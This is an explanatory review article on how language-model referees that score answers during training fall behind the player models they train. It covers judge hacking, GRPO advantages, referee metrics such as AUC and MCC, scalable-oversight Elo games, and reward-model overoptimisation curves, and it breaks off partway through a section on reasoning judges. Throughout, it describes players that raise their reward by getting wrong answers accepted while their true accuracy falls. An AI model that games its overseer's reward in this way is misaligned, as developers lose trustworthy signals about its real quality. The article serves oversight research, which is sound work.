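# Capability gaps between model referees and the players they judge

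## What is a model referee, and how do players come to outperform it?

A model referee is a language model whose verdicts serve as the reward in another model's training. The model being trained, called the player, writes an answer. The referee scores it, and the training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many papers call the referee a judge and the player a policy. Developers use model referees when no program can check the answer, such as when assessing the quality of an essay or how hard working code will be to maintain. The method is cheap and can be applied to many kinds of tasks. Its main weakness is that the referee usually doesn't improve during training as the player does.

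### Games settled by rules, and tasks that are not

Self-play, in which a model learns from contests with itself, had its best-known successes in board games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a Go program that started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that its reward came from applying the rules of the game to the final position, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

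This scorer only works out who won a finished game of Go and cannot play at all, while AlphaZero plays better than any human. This gap in playing strength does no harm because the scorer makes no mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) makes the same point about people. No human could tell AlphaZero what to play next, but self-play still took it past human level because the winner of a finished game is computationally easy to verify.

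Most of what people ask of a language model has no such rulebook, but OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed applying self-play to language anyway. Two agents argue over a question, and a human decides which argued better. The human can be wrong, and OpenAI listed the possibility that humans are poor judges among the proposal's limits. If a language model replaces the human, the result is judged self-play, in which copies of one model compete or take opposing roles and a referee decides the outcome.

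*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a 2026 survey, found that self-play research is concentrated in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a compiler or a symbolic checker can still judge answers by fixed rules.

*SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended tasks, where the model grades its own answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. Outside self-play, model referees already help train released systems. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code. For answers that can't be verified, it describes a model that compares them with a fixed reference response.

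### One training step

The training runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) included a grade-school problem about how many pictures three people drew altogether. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, so the answer is 5 + 8 + 28 = 41.

Suppose the player samples eight answers. Two reach the correct answer, 41, and the other six are wrong. Two of the wrong ones set out their working neatly and get 5, 8 and 28 right, but then add them up to 31. The referee gets the question and the proposed solution, but no answer key. Wang's prompt asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward grew with the referee's preference for "Yes" over "No". Simpler set-ups give a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Suppose the referee accepts both correct answers and both neat wrong ones.

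This mistake occurred at step 57 of one of Wang's runs, when a referee with 7 billion parameters accepted the total of 31 from a player with 1.5 billion.

The training algorithm in Wang's experiments, and in many others, is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It compares each answer with its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how hard the update pushes that answer's probability up or down. For a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of an accepted answer as √(7(1 − q) / 8q), where q is the share of the group that the referee accepts. Here q is one half. The table compares the pushes from this referee with those from a perfect grader.

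| Answers | Number | Advantage under the referee | Advantage under a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 2 | +0.94 | +1.62 |
| Wrong, accepted | 2 | +0.94 | −0.54 |
| Wrong, rejected | 4 | −0.94 | −0.54 |

Training therefore reinforces the sum that comes to 31 as strongly as the sum that comes to 41. It also reinforces the correct answers less, because they no longer stand out from the group. Harder problems make this worse. If all eight answers are wrong and the referee accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight. A perfect grader would have given all eight answers zero, and the player would have learned nothing from the group.

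One step of this kind barely changes a model. But Lyu and colleagues ran 300 steps with 32 problems each, and the referee had to score 76,800 answers in a single run. Over that many scores, random errors tend to cancel out, while an error that the referee repeats on a certain kind of answer adds up. Lyu and colleagues explain that training can reinforce a flaw only when the player samples it and the referee rewards it.

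### Telling improvement from exploitation

A player earns more reward whether it is getting better at arithmetic or at producing neat wrong sums, so the reward alone can't show which is happening. To tell them apart, researchers need a gold label, a trusted record of whether each answer is correct, which they keep for measurement and hide from the referee. Lyu and colleagues used a program that compares the player's final answer with a reference, and it agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 answers.

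This explains why so many of the experiments use mathematics, where nobody needs a model referee. The researchers have the answers and withhold them to imitate tasks that have none. On open-ended tasks, they need a substitute for known answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which covers medical and scientific questions, used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, only for the final evaluation of players that smaller referees had trained.

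 A larger grader is still a model, though, and it may share the smaller one's blind spots.

With gold labels in hand, a wrong answer that the referee accepts counts as a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The referee's overall acceptance rate then splits into two parts:

acceptance = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate)

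Acceptance can rise because the player's answers become more accurate, which is the purpose of the training, or because its wrong answers become easier to mistake for right ones. Exploitation is a rise in reward that comes from misjudged outputs rather than better ones. Papers also call it reward hacking or judge hacking. The word "exploitation" doesn't imply that the player intends it, since the update rule in the table above is enough to produce it.

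In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model wrote answers to grade-school problems, judged them itself without a reference, and then trained on its own verdicts. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. By the formula, wrong answers already accounted for about 0.51 of the initial 0.72 pass rate, so the referee was unreliable before training began. Zhou had also deliberately suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of room for errors, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how large the effect usually is.

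A natural worry is that such players simply had nothing left to learn. Wang tested this by running the same recipe with gold labels as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter player gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy on held-out problems. Under a referee of its own size, the same player fell from 61% to 43% over 150 steps, while the referee's acceptance of its answers climbed from 78% to 99%. (A smaller player gained nothing detectable even from gold labels, so for that one the worry stands.)

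### Why players overtake their referees

In most of these experiments the referee is frozen, meaning it receives no updates while the player trains. Improving it would require new trusted verdicts, which these tasks lack. So even a referee that starts out as capable as its player can fall behind.

The referee is often less capable than the player from the start. It has to read every answer the player writes, and some set-ups poll it several times per answer, so developers have a strong reason to keep its running cost low. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often prefer a smaller model specially trained as a judge to a prompted frontier model, partly because the smaller model judges better. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a referee with 1.7 billion parameters produced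 a higher-scoring player than one with 8 billion, though the two referees also used different scoring methods.

A referee can also be weaker than the player because it is older. When a developer trains a new model, the best finished model available is the previous one. For example, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the previous generation, to score answers in part of Qwen3's training. That referee had a reference answer to compare against, which is far easier than judging without one.

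In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 post for Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight Team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect the pattern to spread, with current-generation AI systems supplying the reward for training the next generation. They call this their best guess about how AI development will go, and it doesn't commit the company to anything. They reason that nearly every task has some part that no program can check, and that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than people can review quickly.

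The paper behind the post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), imitates that future on a small scale. The referee was a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the player was a stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The task was competition-style mathematics. When the referee solved the held-out problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The player began slightly below that level and passed it after a little training.

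### Why a weaker referee is not hopeless

The player in that experiment reached a peak of 72.6% when trained on the referee's verdicts alone, with no opponent to criticise its answers. If a referee could teach only what it can do itself, the player should have stalled at around 66.7%. The player had more latent ability than its referee, and the verdicts were good enough to draw some of it out.

Model referees can be good enough because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to confirm the result is trivial. Complexity theory has much stronger results of this kind. In one that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recall, a verifier with modest computing time can question an untrusted prover of unlimited power to check computations that the verifier could never feasibly carry out itself. Rubrics help a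 referee more modestly, by breaking one vague judgement into several narrow ones. In a *QUBRIC* (2026) experiment, a 32-billion-parameter referee with rubrics was competitive as a source of reward with one of 235 billion parameters and with a proprietary frontier model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the classical theorems cover tasks with mathematically precise definitions, and that some of these theorems fail when verification depends on calls to a black box such as human judgement. Their paper recovers a version of the guarantee by making two provers compete, which is the theoretical case for debate.

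Checking an answer can also be nearly as hard as solving the problem. Kenton and colleagues instructed their referee to rule on the final answer, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A referee that spots a flawed step still does not know whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem itself. Even when a check is easy, a referee can fail to make it. Confirming Randy, Peter and Quincy's total takes one line of addition, but a model nearly five times the player's size accepted the incorrect answer of 31.

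So a weaker referee starts with an advantage, but not a permanent one. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the accuracy of the player without an opponent fell from 72.6% as training went on, while its reward from the same referee, on the same kind of problem, kept rising. When does the advantage of checking answers over producing them run out, and does that depend on how far ahead the player is, or on how many errors the referee was making to begin with?

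## How is the capability gap between a referee and its players measured?

Researchers have no standard way to measure how much more capable a player is than its referee. Some compare the sizes of the two models, or how many problems each can solve. Others measure how well the referee judges, or how often it wins a contest against the player. These measures can rank the same pairs of models differently, so a claim that exploitation worsens as the gap widens is hard to interpret unless its author says which measure they used.

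### Size and solve rate

The easiest measure is the ratio of the two models' parameter counts, where parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. You can calculate it without running either model, and within one family of models the larger one is usually more capable.

Size ratio is a poor guide to the capability gap across model families. Wang paired a player of 0.5 billion parameters with three referees from different families, all about 15 or 16 times its size. The referees scored 0.829, 0.842 and 0.885 at telling the player's correct answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest referee did not score highest. A newer model can also perform well despite being small. Wang's smallest referee, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, nearly as many as a player two and a half times its size (61%).

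In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ranked their five models by loss rather than parameter count because the models had learned from different pre-training data. Loss here measures how badly each model predicted human-written text after fine-tuning.

Solve rates give a more direct comparison. The referee and the player attempt the same problems separately, and the gap is the difference in the share each gets right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports these rates for the five pairs in its debate experiments. The parameter ratios in the table below come from the models' names.

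| Player | Referee | Task | Parameter ratio | Player solves | Referee solves | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 3.5 | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 6 | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 8.8 | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | Not public | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 |
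| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | Not public | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles whose solver must produce an exact grid of coloured cells. Gemini 3 Flash solves one in eight of the puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solves five in eight. By comparison, the models in two of the programming pairs are less than 9 points apart.

The measured gap depends on the test as well as the models. When a test is so easy that both models get nearly everything right, the gap almost disappears, even if they differ widely on harder tasks. A low solve rate also doesn't show whether a model can referee. Gemini 3 Flash might recognise a correct grid that it could never have produced, or it might accept a wrong one, so researchers have to test its judging directly.

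### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is how well a referee separates correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, can be a very misleading measure of this. In the earlier example of eight answers, the referee wrongly accepted two incorrect sums and judged the other six answers correctly. A referee that rejected everything unread would also be right six times, because only two of the answers were correct.

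Researchers therefore use measures that give no credit for always returning the same verdict. One is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the referee scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The other common measures start from four counts. TP is the number of correct answers that the referee accepts, and FN the number of correct answers that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and TN the number of wrong answers that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two scores, one for each kind of answer:

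F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four counts into one formula. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In the example, TP is 2, FN is 0, FP is 2 and TN is 4.

| | Accuracy | AUC | Macro-F1 | MCC |
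|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee in the example | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Referee that rejects everything | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 (by convention) |

AUC doesn't depend on the referee's threshold for accepting an answer. That makes it convenient for comparing referees, but a referee with a high AUC can still accept many wrong answers. Wang's 7-billion-parameter referee had an AUC of 0.873 on the 1.5-billion-parameter player's answers, but at the threshold where it accepted 80% of the correct answers, it also accepted 22% of the wrong ones.

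Macro-F1 and MCC score the verdicts themselves. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of correct answers varied between their settings and some conditions made referees more inclined to agree with the player. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly because it can detect a player exploiting the referee, either by getting wrong answers accepted or, as a critic, by getting right ones rejected.

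Both measures count accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally bad, but the two errors affect training differently. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer reinforces the player's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Under GRPO, however, a wrongful rejection can also make the correct answer less likely. A single score for each referee would not show that, on ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.5 leaned towards rejecting correct answers and Gemini 3 Flash leaned towards accepting wrong ones.

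A referee's discrimination score also depends on the player it judges. Wang tested four referees on answers from both players, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger player's answers. The AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.873 for the 7-billion-parameter referee and from 0.762 to 0.697 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama referee. The AUC therefore already reflects part of the capability gap, and a referee's score on one model's answers may overestimate how well it can judge a stronger model's.

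The measured gap also depends on the wording of the prompt. Elasky and colleagues had two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 and 122 billion parameters, judge the same set of programming answers. Under the original prompt, which told the referee to be sceptical and to work through an example for itself, the smaller model had a macro-F1 of 0.661 and the larger one 0.801, a gap of 14 points. Under a simpler prompt, the scores were 0.746 and 0.788, a gap of 4 points.

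The simpler prompt had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B, whose macro-F1 fell from 0.792 to 0.723, perhaps partly because it returned more verdicts in a broken format. Under the original prompt, gpt-oss-20B judged considerably better than Qwen3.5-35B, although it solved fewer of the problems (59.0% against 65.2%). The two were judging different players' answers, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, both were between 8 and 9 points behind their players in solve rate, and from that gap alone one would have expected them to be about equally good referees.

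### Subtracting the player's score from the referee's

Wang wanted a single number for the gap, for an experiment that crossed several players with several referees. The formula uses the logit, which turns a proportion p into the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

gap = logit(referee's AUC) − logit(player's accuracy)

The logit stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50, which reflects how much harder it is to remove the last few errors. A positive gap is meant to show that the referee is more capable than the player.

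The 7-billion-parameter referee has an AUC of 0.873 (logit 1.93), and the 1.5-billion-parameter player has an accuracy of 0.61 (logit 0.45). The gap is the difference between the logits, 1.48, or 1.49 in Wang's calculation from unrounded figures. For a 3-billion-parameter referee with an AUC of 0.844 (logit 1.69) and the 0.5-billion-parameter player with an accuracy of 0.33 (logit −0.71), the gap is 2.40. The second referee judges slightly worse than the first, but its gap is larger because its player is much weaker.

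AUC measures judging and accuracy measures solving, so the same value means different things on the two scales. A coin flip would achieve an AUC of 0.5, whereas an accuracy of 0.5 on problems with open-ended numerical answers takes real ability. If a coin refereed the 0.5-billion-parameter player, the formula would give a gap of 0 − (−0.71), or 0.71 in the coin's favour.

The same problem occurs with a real pair. Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter referee solved about as many of the held-out problems as the player of the same size (60.5% and 61%). But the formula gives the referee a lead of 0.29, which is less than the coin's lead over the smaller player.

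Zero on this scale therefore doesn't mean equal ability. The number can still help to compare pairs, but when several referees judge the same player, it ranks them exactly as AUC alone would, because the player's term is the same for all of them. The formula adds information only when the players differ, and the result then depends on how much a unit of judging counts relative to a unit of solving. Nothing in the formula justifies counting them equally. Wang had recorded few of the referees' own solve rates, so for most pairs the referee's solving could not be compared with the player's.

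### How much checking adds to generating

Another approach is to measure how much better a model is at checking answers than at writing them. In an early example, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities within the same model: writing an answer, discriminating between sound and flawed answers, and critiquing, or describing the flaw in words. They trained each model on all three tasks together, so a difference between the abilities could not come from one model knowing more than another.

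The researchers found no clear sign that critiquing was catching up with discrimination as their models grew. They took this to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge they don't express as critiques. This gap within a single model matters wherever a player has to explain an error to a referee.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the distance between generating and verifying a formal definition that also works for two different models. One model generates many answers and another scores them. The scores then decide which answers to keep, or how much weight each one gets. In the simplest case, where the verifier just filters the answers:

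generation-verification gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

In the worked example, filtering raises accuracy from 2 in 8 to 2 in 4, so the gap is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

A large gap is good here because the player could learn from the referee's verdicts. With a gap of zero, filtering is no better than picking answers at random.

This definition avoids the coin problem, since a coin's verdicts would leave accuracy unchanged. But if a player is already 99% accurate, the gap can't exceed 0.01, even with a perfect referee. Song and colleagues therefore also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room left for improvement. In the example this is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. They add that a 99% accurate model's few errors are likely to be very subtle, so it may take a very strong verifier to find any of them.

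They sampled 128 answers to each problem and tried many pairings of models. The gap grew as the verifier became more capable with the generator held fixed, and shrank as the generator became more capable with the verifier held fixed. Some small models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had a gap of zero or less on their own answers under nearly every method of verification, although they solved a fair number of problems. Checking answers is therefore not easier than solving problems for every model.

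Of all the measures, this one comes closest to what training does with a referee's verdicts. But it describes a single round of filtering, before the player has adapted to the referee. (Performance gap recovered, despite its name, measures how much of a known distance a training method closes.)

Elasky and colleagues used the term "generator-verifier gap" more loosely, for a model's accuracy at checking answers minus its accuracy at solving the problems. The models solved 60–74% of the problems and were 76–91% accurate when checking answers. Guessing can inflate this gap because a guess is more likely to be right when checking an answer than when solving a problem.

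They also compared a critic with a referee by subtracting the referee's macro-F1 from the critic's on the same answers. This critic-judge gap measures both models on the same skill, so it is much easier to interpret. For the gpt-oss pair, the gap was slightly negative, even though the player solved 8.7 percentage points more of the problems than the referee.

### Elo ratings

Where a referee and a player are on opposite sides of a game, researchers can rate them as chess federations rate players. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight. They fitted Elo ratings to the results. If the overseer has rating E₁ and the opponent E₂:

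probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

Two sides with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%. Each additional 400-point gap multiplies the stronger side's odds of winning by ten.

These ratings are task-specific, and each model has two, one for overseeing and one for opposing. A general Elo rating is meant to measure broad ability. Engels and colleagues took their general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

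They expected the task-specific rating to rise with the general one only over a middle range, because below some level a model can't play the game at all, and above another it already plays perfectly. They checked this with a counting game in which players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Once a model had found the winning strategy, more general ability brought no further gain.

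A 400-point gap in general Elo does not necessarily mean a 400-point gap in a particular game. In debates over questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give true answers, referees' ratings rose with general ability but debaters' ratings stayed flat. The general Elo gap between a strong debater and a weak referee would therefore have overstated the debater's advantage.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that some models did not fit the expected pattern when measured by general Elo, particularly at the lower end. This may be because Arena votes reflect what people like as well as how capable a model is. Task-specific Elo avoids this problem, but it needs a game with a winner and enough matches to fit the ratings. It also doesn't show why a referee lost, so one that loses to better arguments can end up with the same rating as one that falls for a bluff.

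### Why persuasive skill is usually missing

Apart from task-specific Elo, these measures are based on model size, solving problems or judging answers. But a player in training is rewarded for getting the referee to accept what it writes, which is a different skill. Two players with the same number of parameters and the same 60% solve rate could differ in this skill if one makes errors that any referee would notice and the other makes errors that look like sound work.

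An experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows that a critic can learn to recognise correct solutions more easily than it learns to persuade a referee. They trained a critic with gold labels on a fixed model's solutions. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it when the frozen referee reached the right verdict after reading what the critic had written, and it improved slowly. They suggest this may be because the referee's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

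Persuasive skill is hard to measure because it depends on which referee the player has to persuade, and because telling persuasion from being right requires gold labels. But Wang's figures allow a rough estimate. With the threshold set to accept 80% of each player's correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter referee accepted 16% of the smaller player's wrong answers and 22% of the larger player's. The other three referees that judged both players also accepted more wrong answers from the larger one.

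This fits with Saunders and colleagues' finding that larger models' answers were harder to critique in summarisation. But it doesn't isolate persuasion, because the larger player's errors may be closer to the right answer, or the problems it still gets wrong may also be hard for the referee. Wang also took these figures before the players had trained against any referee, so the figures can't reflect anything a player learns about its referee during training.

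The debaters' ratings in Engels and colleagues' games come closest to a direct measure, because they are based on how often a debater gets the verdict it argues for. Those debaters were following prompts and had not been trained against the referee.

### A gap that moves

All of these numbers measure the gap at one moment. Kenton and colleagues' player started with a slightly lower solve rate than the referee, but after they trained it on gold labels, it reached 77.3%, almost 11 points above the referee's solve rate. The starting solve rates did not indicate this because they measured only the player's performance at that point, not what training could bring out. The parameter ratio stayed the same throughout.

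A frozen referee's discrimination also changes as the player's answers change. When Kenton and colleagues trained the player without a critic, the referee's MCC declined steadily. A score measured before training can therefore go out of date within a single run.

Updating the player's accuracy without updating the referee's AUC makes the estimated gap less accurate. When Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter player trained under the referee of its own size, its accuracy fell to 43%, and the referee ended up accepting nearly everything. Putting the new accuracy into the logit formula with the old AUC would make the referee's lead appear to grow from 0.29 to 1.02. A meaningful estimate requires measuring the AUC again on the player's current answers, which takes gold labels.

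The gap also widens between model generations if developers train better players and keep the old referee. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

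At four months per doubling, the horizon doubles three times in a year. Suppose a developer freezes a referee that can complete one-hour tasks, and a year later uses it to train a player from the newest generation. That player could complete tasks of about eight hours, or about seven at the Institute's slightly slower rate.

This doesn't mean the referee has become eight times worse at judging, because a time horizon is measured on tasks that a model completes by itself, while a referee reads work that another model has already finished. It still judges last year's answers as well as it did. How much worse it does on the new player's answers depends on how hard they are to check, which needn't grow with the length of the task. Eight hours of work might produce a program that a few tests can check in a minute, or a research report that takes days to verify. To find out how far the referee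 has fallen behind, the developer would need to get gold labels for a sample of the new player's answers and measure the referee's discrimination on them.

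## What happens in training when players are optimised against an imperfect referee?

When a player is trained against an imperfect referee, the true quality of its answers usually rises at first and then falls, while the referee's reward keeps rising. Google DeepMind's player followed this pattern. Researchers call it overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

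### The first careful measurement

Measuring this decline takes a very large number of trusted judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model, a language model adapted to give each answer a single score. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the referees, which were smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a player with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

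The player was optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the player writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which leaves the player unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores update the player.

They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised player and the starting model. To calculate it, you sample answers from the optimised player, divide each answer's probability under that player by its probability under the starting model, take the natural logarithm and average the results. An unchanged player has a divergence of 0. If the starting model gave a certain answer 1% of the time and the trained player always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n, the divergence is given by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

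KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. With natural logarithms throughout, the gold reward followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the starting player's average at 0. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon and how steeply the improvement reverses.

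Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Suppose α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 in the reinforcement learning formula. The gold reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1 = 2, so d = e², or about 7.4, and the reward is βd, or about 2.2. The whole gain has disappeared when log d = α/β = 3, at a d of about 20. The table repeats the calculation with a slightly smaller β.

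| | β = 0.30 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 55 | 181 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| d where the gain is gone | 20.1 | 36.6 |

Cutting β by a sixth raises the best achievable gold reward by about half and lets training go nearly twice as far before gold reward starts to fall. Under this formula, the gain always disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. In Gao and colleagues' runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a player that peaked at step 100 would be back to its starting quality at around step 270. The decline is gradual at first, so a developer who overshoots slightly loses little of the gain. At twice the peak's distance, the player still has about 60% of its best gain.

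These curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less regular. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model much lower (−0.34). But from 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. So the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues could ignore them because they had defined the gold scores as the truth, but anyone who wants to know whether the answers are really better can't ignore them.

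### Why gold reward falls, and what a larger referee changes

Under reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. With a larger proxy, the peak was therefore later and higher, but the early gains were no faster. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and β again fell as the proxies grew.

Gao and colleagues suggest that two different things are going wrong. One is noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent random error. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both are normally distributed:

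expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)]

When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. But this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall, because a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score.

They attribute the fall mainly to the player's answers becoming different from those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped improving the answers. On this reading, β falls as proxies get larger because larger proxies judge unfamiliar answers more accurately.

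More training data also helped the proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, the peak gold reward rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) grows very slowly, increasing by only about 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

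Their theory also gives a stopping rule, under which the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only in proportion to log M. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, without training a player, so it's unclear how well the rule carries over to reinforcement learning.

### A larger player, a penalty and a fresh referee

A more capable player does not necessarily exploit a referee sooner. Gao and colleagues trained players with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The two players' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger player started from a higher gold score and gained less from training.

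This is some evidence against the idea that exploitation gets worse as the capability gap widens, but it comes from only two sizes of player, both from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that the formulas might not hold for players that could.

A common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the player's KL divergence from the starting model. In their experiments, this had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. At any given divergence, a player trained with the penalty earned no more gold reward than one trained without it, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

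Replacing the referee looks more promising, at least on paper. Suppose a developer divides training into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh comparisons for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes:

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far away. In the example with β = 0.3, using two referees in succession would raise the peak gold reward from 2.2 to 4.4. Gao and colleagues didn't test this and expected it to fail beyond some number of stages. Each stage also needs new trusted judgements.

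KL divergence is a poor way to compare training methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. Within one method, though, the curves have held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

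### When the gold referee is fooled too

Newer referees can reason in writing before they give a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them safer to train against. The study followed Gao and colleagues' design, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold referee scoring answers from 0 to 9.

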